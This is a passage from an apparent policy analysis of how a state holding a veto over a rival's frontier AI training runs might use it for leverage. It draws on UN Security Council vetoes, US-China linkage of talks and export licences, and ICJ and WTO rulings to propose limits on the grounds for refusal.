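| Case | Alternative to the blocked mission | What the refusal or threat won | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1996 | More troops, at Canada's expense | A smaller and shorter UN mandate | Days |
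| Guatemala, 1997 | None ready | A reported promise about the General Assembly | 10 days |
| Macedonia, 1999 | NATO troops | Nothing until the switch in 2001 | Almost 28 months |
| Bosnia, 2002 | European police, due to take over in 2003 | A year's immunity, renewed once | 12 days |

Macedonia's prime minister apparently preferred the alternative to the UN force, so losing the force would have hurt him little, and he conceded almost nothing. When the government wanted international help with a war on its own territory two years later, it had more to fear from a Chinese veto. Guatemala had no alternative, because the peace agreement required a UN mechanism. Bosnia also seems to fit this pattern, even though the European Union was already preparing to take over the police work there, because the United States threatened peacekeeping as a whole, and nobody had a replacement for that.

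A veto over AI training could work in the same way. If B can refuse only one run, A may have other uses for its chips, and another laboratory may have a run that is nearly as good. But if B can refuse every run as it comes up, A must either give in or leave the agreement.

Outside options do not explain why China carried out a veto threat that was unlikely to work. China may have misjudged Macedonia, or it may have wanted to deter other governments from recognising Taiwan. Taiwan was courting Albania, Montenegro and Kosovo at the time, and none of them recognised it. The veto may have deterred them, but Taiwan's promises of money had also lost much of their credibility by then, and the evidence can't separate the two explanations.

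Critics in Macedonia and abroad said that the government should have waited to recognise Taiwan until the UN force was extended. It would then have had six months before the next vote. A state that depends on a veto-holder's approval has good reason to make controversial decisions soon after a renewal and avoid them shortly before one. Under the three-month expiry in Aarne and Petrie's example, A would hardly ever have a safe time to announce an arms sale.

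### How often it happens

From 1991 to October 2026, permanent members cast about 70 vetoes, counting a joint veto by China and Russia as one. The vetoes on Guatemala, Macedonia and Bosnia, which were cast over unrelated disputes, make up about 4 per cent of these. The great majority were about the subject on the agenda, most often Israel and the Palestinians, Syria or Ukraine. In those cases the veto-holder was protecting an ally or itself and would not have dropped its veto in return for a concession on another issue.

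Like most vetoes, the latest ones were probably not leverage in an unrelated dispute. On 17 September 2026, China and Russia vetoed a draft on Iran's nuclear programme, having rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran a year earlier. On 30 October, Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara. It had declined to support the Council's 2025 resolution on the territory, which leaned towards Morocco's plan for it. Each veto therefore has an explanation within its own dispute, though a private demand over another issue remains possible. The public record of the Macedonian vote would not have revealed such a demand either.

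Extending the count further back would raise the share of linked vetoes, because it would add many from the deadlock over UN membership between 1946 and 1955, when the Soviet Union blocked the West's candidates while its own were kept out.

For someone designing an AI veto, 4 per cent is probably the wrong figure, because permanent members had strong reasons to oppose most of the resolutions they vetoed anyway. Approvals of peacekeeping missions are more like approvals of ordinary training runs, because permanent members rarely object to them for their own sake. Permanent members have vetoed a peacekeeping mission's mandate or funding only six or seven times since 1991, and three of these vetoes were linked to unrelated disputes. The others were two on Cyprus, one on Georgia and, depending on how one classifies it, the one on Western Sahara. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is what one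 would expect, because a sudden refusal of a routine request is more likely to have another cause when honest objections are rare.

Vetoes can also be counted by country. China rarely used its veto after it took over the Chinese seat in 1971. Winfield (1999), in *China Vetoes*, counts the Macedonia veto as its fifth, and Tubilewicz counts it as the fourth. Two of these vetoes were over Taiwan. Other states could infer little from China's restraint about what it would do when they touched the issue it cared about most. This is the kind of exceptional, high-stakes case that Williamson warns about.

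China has not repeated the tactic. Since 1999 it has cast all its vetoes together with Russia, and none has blocked a mission in a country that recognised Taiwan. It sent police to a later UN mission in Haiti while Haiti still had relations with Taipei. The criticism in 1997 and 1999 may have deterred China from using the tactic again. China may also have needed it less as its economic influence grew and the number of Taiwan's diplomatic allies fell from 28 in 2001 to about a dozen.

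### Vetoes that never reach a vote

A count of vetoes leaves out the Haiti case, because China voted for the resolution. Council members negotiate most drafts in private, and sponsors who learn that a permanent member will vote against a text usually rewrite or drop it. Diplomats call this a hidden veto. The record then shows a unanimous vote, as with Haiti, or no vote.

Some hidden vetoes work without a threat. Haq reports that when Haiti's president mentioned Taiwan in a speech to the UN in 1994, Haitian diplomats hurried to remove the mention from the transcript. He also reports that South Africa broke with Taiwan in late 1996, and that UN sources thought it wanted to avoid a Chinese veto of Salim Ahmed Salim, a Tanzanian diplomat it might support for Secretary-General. The South African story is weak evidence because it rests on unnamed sources, France might also have vetoed Salim, and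 he did not run. But if it is even partly true, China made a major diplomatic gain without having to refuse anything.

Nobody knows how often the threat of a veto wins concessions in an unrelated dispute, because officials who give way in advance have little reason to admit it. The vetoes that are cast are probably a biased sample, since they come from cases where somebody miscalculated, as the Macedonian government did, or where the sponsors forced a vote. Russia complained that the sponsors had put the Guatemalan draft to a vote without leaving time for talks that might have succeeded. If they had waited another ten days, China might have obtained the same promise without casting a veto, and the voting record would show no sign of the dispute.

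An AI agreement that recorded only formal refusals would also miss the veto's wider influence. State A might delay an arms sale until its licences had been renewed, or decide not to submit a training run for approval during a crisis. Inspectors could report years of smooth approvals while the veto was changing State A's foreign policy.

### What changes when the target is a great power

Guatemala, Haiti and Macedonia were poor, needed something that China could withhold with almost no harm to itself, and had no way to retaliate. The United States and China could each respond to a blocked training run by blocking the other's runs or raising tariffs. In the worked example, A's ability to block B's runs cut the concession from 24 to 6. In this respect, B could extract less than the Taiwan cases suggest.

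Other differences point the opposite way. Canada could supply the missing troops in Haiti, and NATO could station troops in Macedonia. No third party can perform A's training run for it under an agreement that binds everybody, so A's only comparable alternative is to leave the agreement. The stakes are also much larger, because A could lose months of progress in AI rather than a few million dollars' worth of peacekeeping.

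B's reputation might also suffer less than China's did. China had to cast its vetoes in public, against thirteen or fourteen other members who wanted the missions to go ahead. An inspector could refuse a training run inside a secret facility, citing technical details that no outsider can check. Many governments would be glad to see a rival's model delayed, whatever the reason.

China has never used its Security Council veto to press the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan. If Voeten's argument is right, this is poor evidence of restraint, because the United States can usually act without a Council resolution and so rarely needs one badly enough to change its Taiwan policy. The delay over Haiti may have been aimed partly at the United States, which got its mission within days with Canada's help. A veto over frontier training runs would give B control of something A could not easily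 get any other way, and China has not had that kind of hold over the United States in the Council.

Bosnia is the closest case to a test between great powers. France and the United Kingdom had vetoes and had joined the court, but both voted for the American exemption within two weeks because they did not want to lose peacekeeping. Neither was a rival of the United States, which probably made it easier to give way. A rival government would also have to worry about looking weak at home and about what B would ask for next time.

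## How rivals have tied arms control and technology licences to other disputes

China, Russia and the United States are the states most likely to hold an AI veto, and each already has smaller forms of leverage over the others. Each can stay away from talks on nuclear weapons or military accidents, or refuse to license exports that a rival's factories need. Since 2022, staying away from talks has won very little, while refusing licences has won more, mostly in disputes over trade and technology.

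### China's suspension of talks over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, became the most senior American politician to visit Taiwan in 25 years. Two days after she left, China cancelled three sets of military meetings, including talks between theatre commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*).

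China chose to cancel talks on subjects that the Biden administration cared about. In *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, Shattuck (2026) argues that Beijing expected the cancellations to hurt the United States more than China. None of the three military meetings took place in the rest of 2022 or in 2023. At a summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume them, but the theatre commanders did not speak until September 2024, 25 months after China cancelled their talks.

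Beijing has gained little from this. Shattuck thinks its punishments made other countries pay more attention to Taiwan, the opposite of what it wanted. Biden could not have met China's demand at the time anyway, because Pelosi led a separate branch of government and decided her own travel. An AI veto-holder could likewise ask A's government to stop something that only A's legislature controls. The government could then be unable to end the refusal even if it were willing to concede.

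At the November 2023 summit, Biden and Xi also agreed to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Those talks therefore began as part of a package that restored contacts cut off over Taiwan.

Nuclear arms control talks broke down next. American and Chinese officials had met on 6 November 2023 for their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 China said it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four packages, together worth just over $1 billion, that Washington had approved or announced since the meeting. They included spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before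 striking. A Chinese spokesman said the talks could continue if the United States respected China's "core interests".

This is very close to the Taiwan case in the worked example, with a round of talks in place of a training run. The refusal did less harm here, because the United States had built nothing that would stand idle until talks resumed. It accused China of undermining strategic stability, said it remained open to measures that would reduce nuclear risks, and offered nothing on Taiwan.

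China said it halted arms control talks with the United States in 2024 over Taiwan, but it may have had another motive. It has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long been reluctant to negotiate limits on them, so it may have used a real grievance over Taiwan to leave talks that it did not much want. That would be the reverse of what it did over Macedonia, when it gave practical reasons for a veto that was almost certainly about Taiwan. Russia was already refusing to discuss nuclear limits with Washington, according to a Reuters report in DZRH News' *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024).

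### Russia's demand in the Iran nuclear talks

Russia came closer to using a veto in March 2022. After 11 months of negotiation, Iran and the major powers seemed about to revive their 2015 agreement, under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments had just imposed sanctions on Russia, a party to the agreement, for invading Ukraine.

On 5 March 2022, during talks to revive the Iran nuclear deal, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked for a written guarantee that Western sanctions over Ukraine would not damage Russia's trade, investment or military cooperation with Iran. Washington dismissed the demand. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the two matters were "totally different", according to Arab News' *Iranian nuclear talks clouded by Russian demands* (2022). The talks paused on 11 March, which the European Union's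 coordinator attributed to unspecified "external factors". The United States Institute of Peace gives this sequence in a timeline.

Four days later Iran's foreign minister went to Moscow, and Lavrov announced that Russia had received written guarantees. They were much narrower than his demand. According to Axios' *Lavrov says Russia received "written guarantees" over Iran deal* (2022), he said they protected the projects covered by the nuclear agreement and the Russian companies working on them. The US State Department told Middle East Eye (*Russia says it has 'received guarantees' from US over Iran nuclear deal*) that it would not punish Russia for those projects but "cannot provide assurances beyond that". The National's *Russia says it has written guarantees on Iran nuclear deal* (2022) read this as a Russian retreat.

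Russia had made one demand related to the agreement and one unrelated to it, and it got only the first. Even that may have gained Russia little, because the agreement needed Russian nuclear work and the United States therefore had its own reasons to leave that work alone. But the assurance had some value, since Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that American officials were considering sanctions on Rosatom, the Russian state company that is the world's biggest maker of nuclear fuel.

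Russia's hold over the talks was weak because the other parties might have gone on without it. The Council on Foreign Relations expected that if Russia was the real obstacle, Iran would eventually ignore its demands and make a deal with the others. It was unclear whether Russia was the obstacle, since British, French and German negotiators blamed the Russian demand while a senior Iranian official blamed Washington's slowness. Later in 2022, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the main obstacle seemed to be a different dispute, apparently over the US designation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist group.

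The parties never revived the agreement. Russia's demand probably wasn't the main reason, but it took up ten days when a deal looked imminent, and Lavrov's announcement did not restore that chance. An AI veto-holder who quickly drops a linked demand may still have made the applicant miss an opportunity.

### China's rare-earth licences

Manufacturers need small amounts of rare earth metals for motors, lasers, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China answered a steep rise in American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of these metals. On 9 October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some goods that foreign factories made with Chinese material.

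The two presidents settled three weeks later in Busan, South Korea. The terms come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025):

- China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. A general licence gives standing permission, so the exporter does not have to apply for each shipment.
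- China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.
- The United States would take 10 percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods and leave its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026.
- The United States would also suspend two other measures for a year. One was a set of penalties on Chinese shipping, and the other was a rule that extended American export controls to companies affiliated with those already on its restricted lists.

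The last item matters most for AI because American export controls cover advanced technology, and China got one of them suspended by threatening an export control of its own. China made concessions in return, including soybean purchases, so the deal was a truce in which both sides stopped withholding things. But Washington had not offered to drop the rule before October.

China then released the minerals slowly, although the Busan fact sheet had said that the general licences amounted to removing the controls. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In September the two governments were still working to bring shipments back to what the White House called appropriate levels. In November shipments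 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that this was deliberate. He said the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Beijing and Washington have now bargained over the same minerals at four meetings in just over a year, counting Shenzhen.

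The bargaining formula assumed that a concession ends the refusal. If B signs only part of what it promised, A keeps losing something each month and B can ask for more. How far B could do this with AI depends on the form of the veto. If B approves a training run with a single signature, it can't take that approval back once the model exists. An operating licence that expires every few months suits this tactic much better, because B could renew it for some data centres, delay the rest, and bargain again at each renewal.

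### Chip licences that the other side did not want

The United States has traded its own licences in much the same way. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and sales stopped. In July it agreed to allow sales again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. In December Donald Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

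Beijing did not accept these offers as readily as Washington had expected. It discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 and then held up purchases of the H200. It wants those companies to use Chinese chips, and its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. The suspicions had some basis, because members of the US Congress had been calling for tracking features in exported chips.

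A licence gives little leverage over a buyer who has decided to do without the goods. China was accepting slower AI progress in the short term so that it would depend less on the United States later, as Klein and colleagues would expect of an exposed firm and Carnegie of an exposed state. The regulator's worry also applies to the hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose, since a chip that stops working when a foreign government does not renew its licence has the feature that Beijing said it feared. China might accept such a chip if its own chips and American ones carried the same lock, but it has shown that it will refuse one when only the other side controls the lock.

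Washington has also kept changing the terms. On 16 November 2026 it issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. AsiaOne reports that a rule further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

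### The AI dialogue of 2026

The two governments have now brought AI safety into this bargaining. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold what the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, on the benefits and risks of the technology, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) describes the rest of the White House fact sheet. The two sides would pursue lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, and work on the rare-earth shortages would continue. They also extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027.

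The two governments described the results differently. According to NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields Coal-Buying Pledge As Tariff Talks Extend*, China's readout confirmed the tariff talks and the extension of the truce, but did not explicitly mention the coal pledge or any agreement to use the phrase "super intelligence".

The incident channel is modest. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited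 results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Letting either country veto the other's training runs would go far beyond those results.

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced few public results. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and that Xi called for more coordination on the risks of AI. Trump told reporters that they had discussed AI. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reports that the promised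 round of the dialogue took place, or gives any new terms for the incident channel.

Whether the two governments are already trading AI talks against other issues depends on what counts as a trade. The September agreements appeared together, but governments normally announce all of a summit's results at once, and nothing in the published terms makes the coal or tariff agreements conditional on the AI dialogue. A public condition or a cancelled AI meeting with a stated reason, as in July 2024, would be better evidence. Neither government has publicly set such a condition for the AI dialogue.

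But in the same Shenzhen meeting, Xi gave Trump a general warning to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. That warning covers the AI dialogue too. Shattuck thinks the dialogue is at immense risk of suspension if an American politician acts in support of Taiwan. He compares it with an order of Czech pianos that China cancelled after a similar quarrel. Unlike the piano seller, who could find another buyer, the United States cannot replace China in an AI dialogue.

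After the May summit, Trump called a large arms package for Taiwan a "negotiating chip" and said that he was reviewing it, according to New Kerala (2026), an Indian news site. In the worked example, B demands the cancellation of a similar sale, though no public evidence connects the Taiwan package to AI.

### Cooperation that survived other quarrels

Even governments that believe in linkage often keep one subject apart from another. Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to understand that it could not cooperate in one area while exploiting tension in another, and he threatened to cancel a summit to make Moscow reduce its support for North Vietnam. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador, disagreed with this approach and compared each negotiation to a separate spin of a roulette wheel. Shattuck, who tells this history, finds that Washington and Moscow later came closer to Thompson's approach,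 and that keeping arms control apart from their other disputes reduced the risk of an accidental war.

The best example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had wanted a package that also dealt with American missile defence. When he separated the missiles from the rest, the two sides were able to sign. The case fits Sebenius's warning about adding issues, since the package had been holding back the one part they could agree on.

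In 1993 Bill Clinton made China's favourable trade status depend on its human rights record. China did not make the progress he had asked for, but in 1994 he renewed the status anyway and dropped the condition. Carrying out the threat would have hurt American importers and exporters too, and China had some reason to doubt that he would do it.

The record since 2022 also contains more cooperation than the suspensions suggest. The military meetings that China cancelled over Pelosi have continued during Trump's second term. At Shenzhen, Xi praised joint work on narcotics and the repatriation of illegal immigrants, two of the subjects that China had suspended in 2022. Xi pressed Trump in September 2026 to say that the United States opposes Taiwanese independence, but Trump did not do so publicly. China still agreed that month to the AI channel, the coal purchases and an early memorandum on military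 crisis communication, and its readout did not mention Taiwan. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite a new chip rule.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), promised to discuss reducing nuclear dangers. Analysts quoted by AsiaOne called their declaration vague, but two years earlier China and Russia had both been refusing such discussions with Washington.

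Cooperation seems to survive when both sides would lose by stopping it, or when the other side would not make concessions to restart it. China may also have kept the Taiwan dispute out of some recent agreements simply because relations with Trump were favourable to it. If so, that separation could end as soon as relations worsen, and the experience of 2022 suggests that restoring it would take more than a year.

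### Where linkage happened and where it paid

| Case | What the refuser withheld | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Military, police and climate talks | American restraint over Taiwan | No visible change in policy |
| Russia, 2022 | Its consent to an Iran deal | Protection for all its trade with Iran | Protection for nuclear projects only |
| China, 2024 | Nuclear arms-control talks | An end to arms sales to Taiwan | No visible change in policy |
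| China, 2025 | Rare earths | Relief from tariffs and export rules | Lower tariffs and a rule suspended for a year |
| United States, 2025 | H20 chips | Rare-earth magnets, at least in part | Some supply, and few chip buyers |

In most of these cases the refuser gave up very little. China could do without a call between commanders, and Russia had less to gain from a restored Iran deal than Iran did. Clinton dropped his threat when carrying it out would have done a lot of harm at home. The refuser's loss from refusing, b in the bargaining formula, therefore seems to explain fairly well when governments link issues. A veto-holder who loses nothing by refusing a training run would be closer to China's position in 2022 than to Clinton's.

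As with the Security Council vetoes, linking disputes worked when the other side badly needed what it was losing and had no good alternative, not simply when refusing did the refuser little harm. American manufacturers without rare earths were in that position. Washington without an arms-control meeting was not, and neither was Lithuania when China boycotted its goods for letting Taiwan open an office in its capital. Lithuania found other markets, Shattuck reports, and in 2026 Beijing settled for reopening its mission there at a lower rank.

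The outcome also depended on what the refuser asked for. China won concessions on tariffs and an export rule, which American officials could suspend for a year and later restore. These concessions were closely related to the dispute in which China had imposed its controls. Russia likewise got the part of its demand that concerned the nuclear deal. China's demands over Taiwan would be much harder for an American government to concede in public, and China made them while withholding talks that Washington did not need.

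An AI veto would share the features that made the rare-earth licences effective, since A would need B's approval and could not get it elsewhere. The evidence suggests that B could win tariff cuts or looser chip controls more easily than a change of policy on Taiwan. But this evidence comes from a handful of cases, and China has not publicly made its rare-earth licences conditional on Taiwan. Nobody has yet seen what concessions China could win on Taiwan with these licences, its strongest lever, and a veto over frontier training might be stronger still.

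## Limiting what may be refused and on what grounds

A drafter can reduce B's leverage by giving it fewer things to refuse and fewer grounds for refusing them. But the first limit may exempt a run that turns out to be dangerous, and the second may one day stop B from refusing for a good reason that the agreement does not allow.

### What needs approval

The simplest rule requires B's signature for every training run above a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues set a low one, 10²² FLOP. Their draft lets anyone keep up to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring, and sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the threshold in about a week at full capacity. The draft also counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a training run, so one model could need several approvals if its later stages are large enough. But the agreement's technical body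 approves in advance a set of small changes that A may make during training, so A need not seek approval for each one.

A fixed threshold covers more runs over time. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a laboratory whose second-tier runs now use a quarter of the threshold would need approval for those too within a year. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could veto a higher threshold, so B could increase the number of requests by blocking the change. Drafters could avoid this by writing a schedule of increases into the agreement, unless, like Scher and colleagues, they aim to halt AI progress.

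B could instead approve each new class of runs once, after which A would only have to declare further runs of the same kind. Aarne and Petrie's veto over novel runs comes close to this. Scher and colleagues also let the technical body presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The difficulty is deciding which runs are new, because if B decides, it is in effect approving every run again. Classes could be defined by size and training method, which are easier to check than novelty. But better methods get more out of the same compute, so a class that was harmless when B approved it may not stay harmless, and class approvals therefore need an end date.

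The third option is a yearly allowance. B approves a total amount of compute, and A uses it for any runs below a size limit. Ansari describes proposed circuits that would count down the allowance on the chip, but no working prototype exists. Until one does, inspectors would have to estimate A's use from its chips, their running time and its electricity consumption.

Suppose A's laboratories plan 60 runs above the threshold this year, three of them larger than any before, and a crisis over Taiwan lasts a month. If every run needs approval, about five requests will fall in that month. If only the three largest need approval, and A spreads them evenly over the year, the chance that one falls in that month is one in four. If the rival instead approves an allowance once a year, the chance that this approval falls in that month is one in twelve.

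However, the allowance puts much more at stake on that one occasion. If A's large runs are worth a total of 25 a month to A, the bargaining formula gives B a concession of (25 − 2) × 6 / 2 = 69 for approving the allowance, compared with 24 for the single frontier run. B would also know the renewal date in advance and could save its demands until then.

Most of that danger disappears if A applies early. If A requests an allowance six months before the old one runs out, a six-month refusal does it no harm, and B can demand little in return for approval. Laboratories can't do the same for individual runs, because they rarely know six months ahead exactly what code they will use. A could also obtain several years' allowance before it builds a data centre. The bargaining would then take place while A could still decide not to build, as Klein and colleagues' printer could still turn down the job.

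An allowance creates a safety risk because B approves a quantity of compute without seeing the models. A drafter could limit this risk by using the allowance for runs of a familiar size and kind and keeping individual approval for the few that are new.

### Which objections count

Scher and colleagues' draft lets an inspector withhold approval without giving a reason. The strictest alternative is a closed list of technical defects, under which a refusal that names none of them is invalid. Each item should be something that a person other than B can check and that A can put right. A short list might look like this:

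| Ground for refusal | What B must show | How A can end the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A required safety test is missing | The test is on the agreed list and has no result in A's application | Run the test |
| The run would use more compute than A declared | A calculation from the code, the chips and the running time | Shrink the run or declare the larger figure |
| The code is not the version A submitted | A mismatch between the two versions | Submit the new version |
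| Inspectors could not see the code or data | A log of the requests that A turned down | Give them access |

When the permitted grounds for refusal are listed, B's motive matters much less. If A hasn't run a required safety test, B may refuse even if it wants to block the training for other reasons. Once A runs the test, B must sign.

B must not be able to create the defect it cites. In Scher and colleagues' draft, B could veto a technique's addition to the approved list and then object, on seemingly technical grounds, that a run uses an unapproved technique. The list of grounds for refusal must also be short. If it includes dozens of minor paperwork rules, almost every application will break one, and B can overlook the mistakes for years and then cite them in a crisis.

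### The closed list for joining the United Nations

The UN Charter has had a closed list of this kind since 1945. Article 4 opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council must recommend each applicant, so any permanent member can veto an application. By 1947 the Soviet Union wanted several applicants admitted together, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could make its vote for one state depend on the admission of others.

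The International Court of Justice's *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948) held, by nine votes to six, that the conditions in Article 4 of the UN Charter were exhaustive and that members had to judge each application on its own merits. A member that accepted that an applicant was qualified could not withhold its consent until another state was admitted.

The opinion had little effect, and two of the reasons are in its text. The judges ruled only on what members said about their votes, because the reasons in a voter's mind were "obviously subject to no control". They also called the conditions for admission "very wide and very elastic", so a member could consider any political factor that it could reasonably and in good faith connect with them. A government that wanted to keep a state out therefore only had to stop mentioning the other applicants and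 say that this one was not peace-loving.

The opinion was also advisory, and nobody could cancel a veto that ignored it. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate, denied that it was a majority opinion. He counted eight of the fifteen judges on his side by adding the six dissenters to two judges who had voted with the majority but written separately.

The rule also constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Sixteen New Members* explains that the United States did not need its veto, partly because most of the Council voted its way at first. It could oppose Soviet-backed applicants on their merits, while the outnumbered Soviet Union had only its veto to bargain with. Five states joined the UN between 1947 and 1950, and then none joined for five years.

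The deadlock ended with the kind of bargain that the court had ruled out. On 8 December 1955 the General Assembly voted 52 to 2, with five abstentions, to ask the Council to consider all eighteen applicants that were not divided countries. The United Nations yearbook for 1955 records that Cuba tried to add a reference to the 1948 opinion and lost heavily. Australia's delegate admitted that he was voting out of political necessity rather than principle.

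Five days later the Council voted on the applicants one by one. China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, vetoed Mongolia. The Soviet Union vetoed thirteen of the others, leaving only four of its own allies. Its delegate blamed "obstruction on the part of one man", according to the UN Security Council's record. The next day he withdrew his vetoes and proposed sixteen states, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved the list by eight votes to none, with three abstentions, and the Assembly admitted all sixteen that evening. Nothing about Italy or Ireland had changed since the Soviet Union vetoed them. The Council had still voted on each state separately, and its resolution recorded that it had "considered separately" every application, so the deal complied with the court's rule in form.

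The UN's list of membership conditions was closed, but only the voters could judge whether an applicant met them. An outsider can't check whether a state loves peace the way they can check whether a laboratory ran a test. The UN's history is also a reason not to ban linkage outright, because a package deal got applicants admitted when the ban had not. But the deal left out Japan, which the Soviet Union vetoed again on 15 December and then proposed admitting together with Mongolia. A and B should therefore be free to approve several of each other's training runs together, provided that neither can withhold an approval it already owes.

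### A general security ground

A closed list of grounds for refusal will not include a danger that nobody foresaw, so B will probably ask for a further right to refuse on security grounds. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade contains a similar exception, which lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". A World Trade Organization panel first ruled on this exception in April 2019.

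The case concerned Russian restrictions on goods travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From 2016 Russia made trucks and trains detour through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and banned some goods from crossing its territory without special permission. Ukraine called this retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security, so the panel had no power to review its claim. The United States argued much the same.

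The WTO panel's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected that argument. It held that a state could not use the exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It then worked through the claim in stages:

- The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It found that there had been one since 2014, given the armed conflict, and that it did not matter who had caused it.
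- Russia had to say which security interests it was protecting. The further an emergency is from war, the more precise a state has to be. Russia offered little more than a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, which the panel found "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so obvious.
- The restrictions had to be plausible as protection. They would have failed only if they had been so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe that this was their purpose.
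- Whether they were necessary was for Russia to decide.

The panel ruled in Russia's favour. It accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to the start of Ukraine's agreement with the European Union, but called this only part of the explanation, because Ukraine's turn towards Europe was connected to the conflict. A state with both security and commercial motives could therefore pass the test. Two years later, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) were still trying to distinguish the two in *Separating the political from the economic*.

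The test excludes some claims. The United States had justified its steel and aluminium tariffs as security measures, arguing that a worldwide surplus of steel was an emergency in international relations (Johnson, *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*). In December 2022 WTO panels rejected this argument. The Office of the US Trade Representative (2022) answered that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member on national security. Washington then appealed to a body that could not hear the case because governments had not agreed on new members for it. The law firm Wiley's note *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* says that this put the disputes on hold indefinitely and spared the United States from changing its tariffs.

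B would pass the WTO's test almost every time. The panel's definition of an emergency includes "heightened tension or crisis", so the quarrel over Taiwan that motivated B's refusal would also give it a legal excuse. A powerful AI model plausibly affects B's security, and B would decide for itself whether refusing was necessary.

An AI agreement needs a narrower version, and the rule suggested earlier for reopening its terms could work here too. B could object only to a new danger from the run itself, and would have to say what change would satisfy it. The agreement could also let B use the general ground only once or twice a year to discourage trivial objections, but B might then save it for a crisis over Taiwan, and could not use it against a third real danger that year.

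### Who judges the reasons

If B judges its own reasons, it can stop a model that it sincerely fears even when A and every expert disagree. Powerful governments want to keep that right. In the transit case China, like the United States, told the panel that states have wide discretion to identify their essential security interests. But China, among other countries, also challenged the American steel tariffs, and it won its case. Governments seem to accept outside review more readily when another government makes the security claim.

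A technical panel could settle the items in the closed list, such as whether a test exists or a calculation of compute is right, but not how much risk B's citizens should bear. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could not reliably settle even the listed items, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The panel's findings of fact would have to be final. A and B would also have to appoint its members and their replacements before any dispute, or B could leave the panel empty, like the WTO's appeals body.

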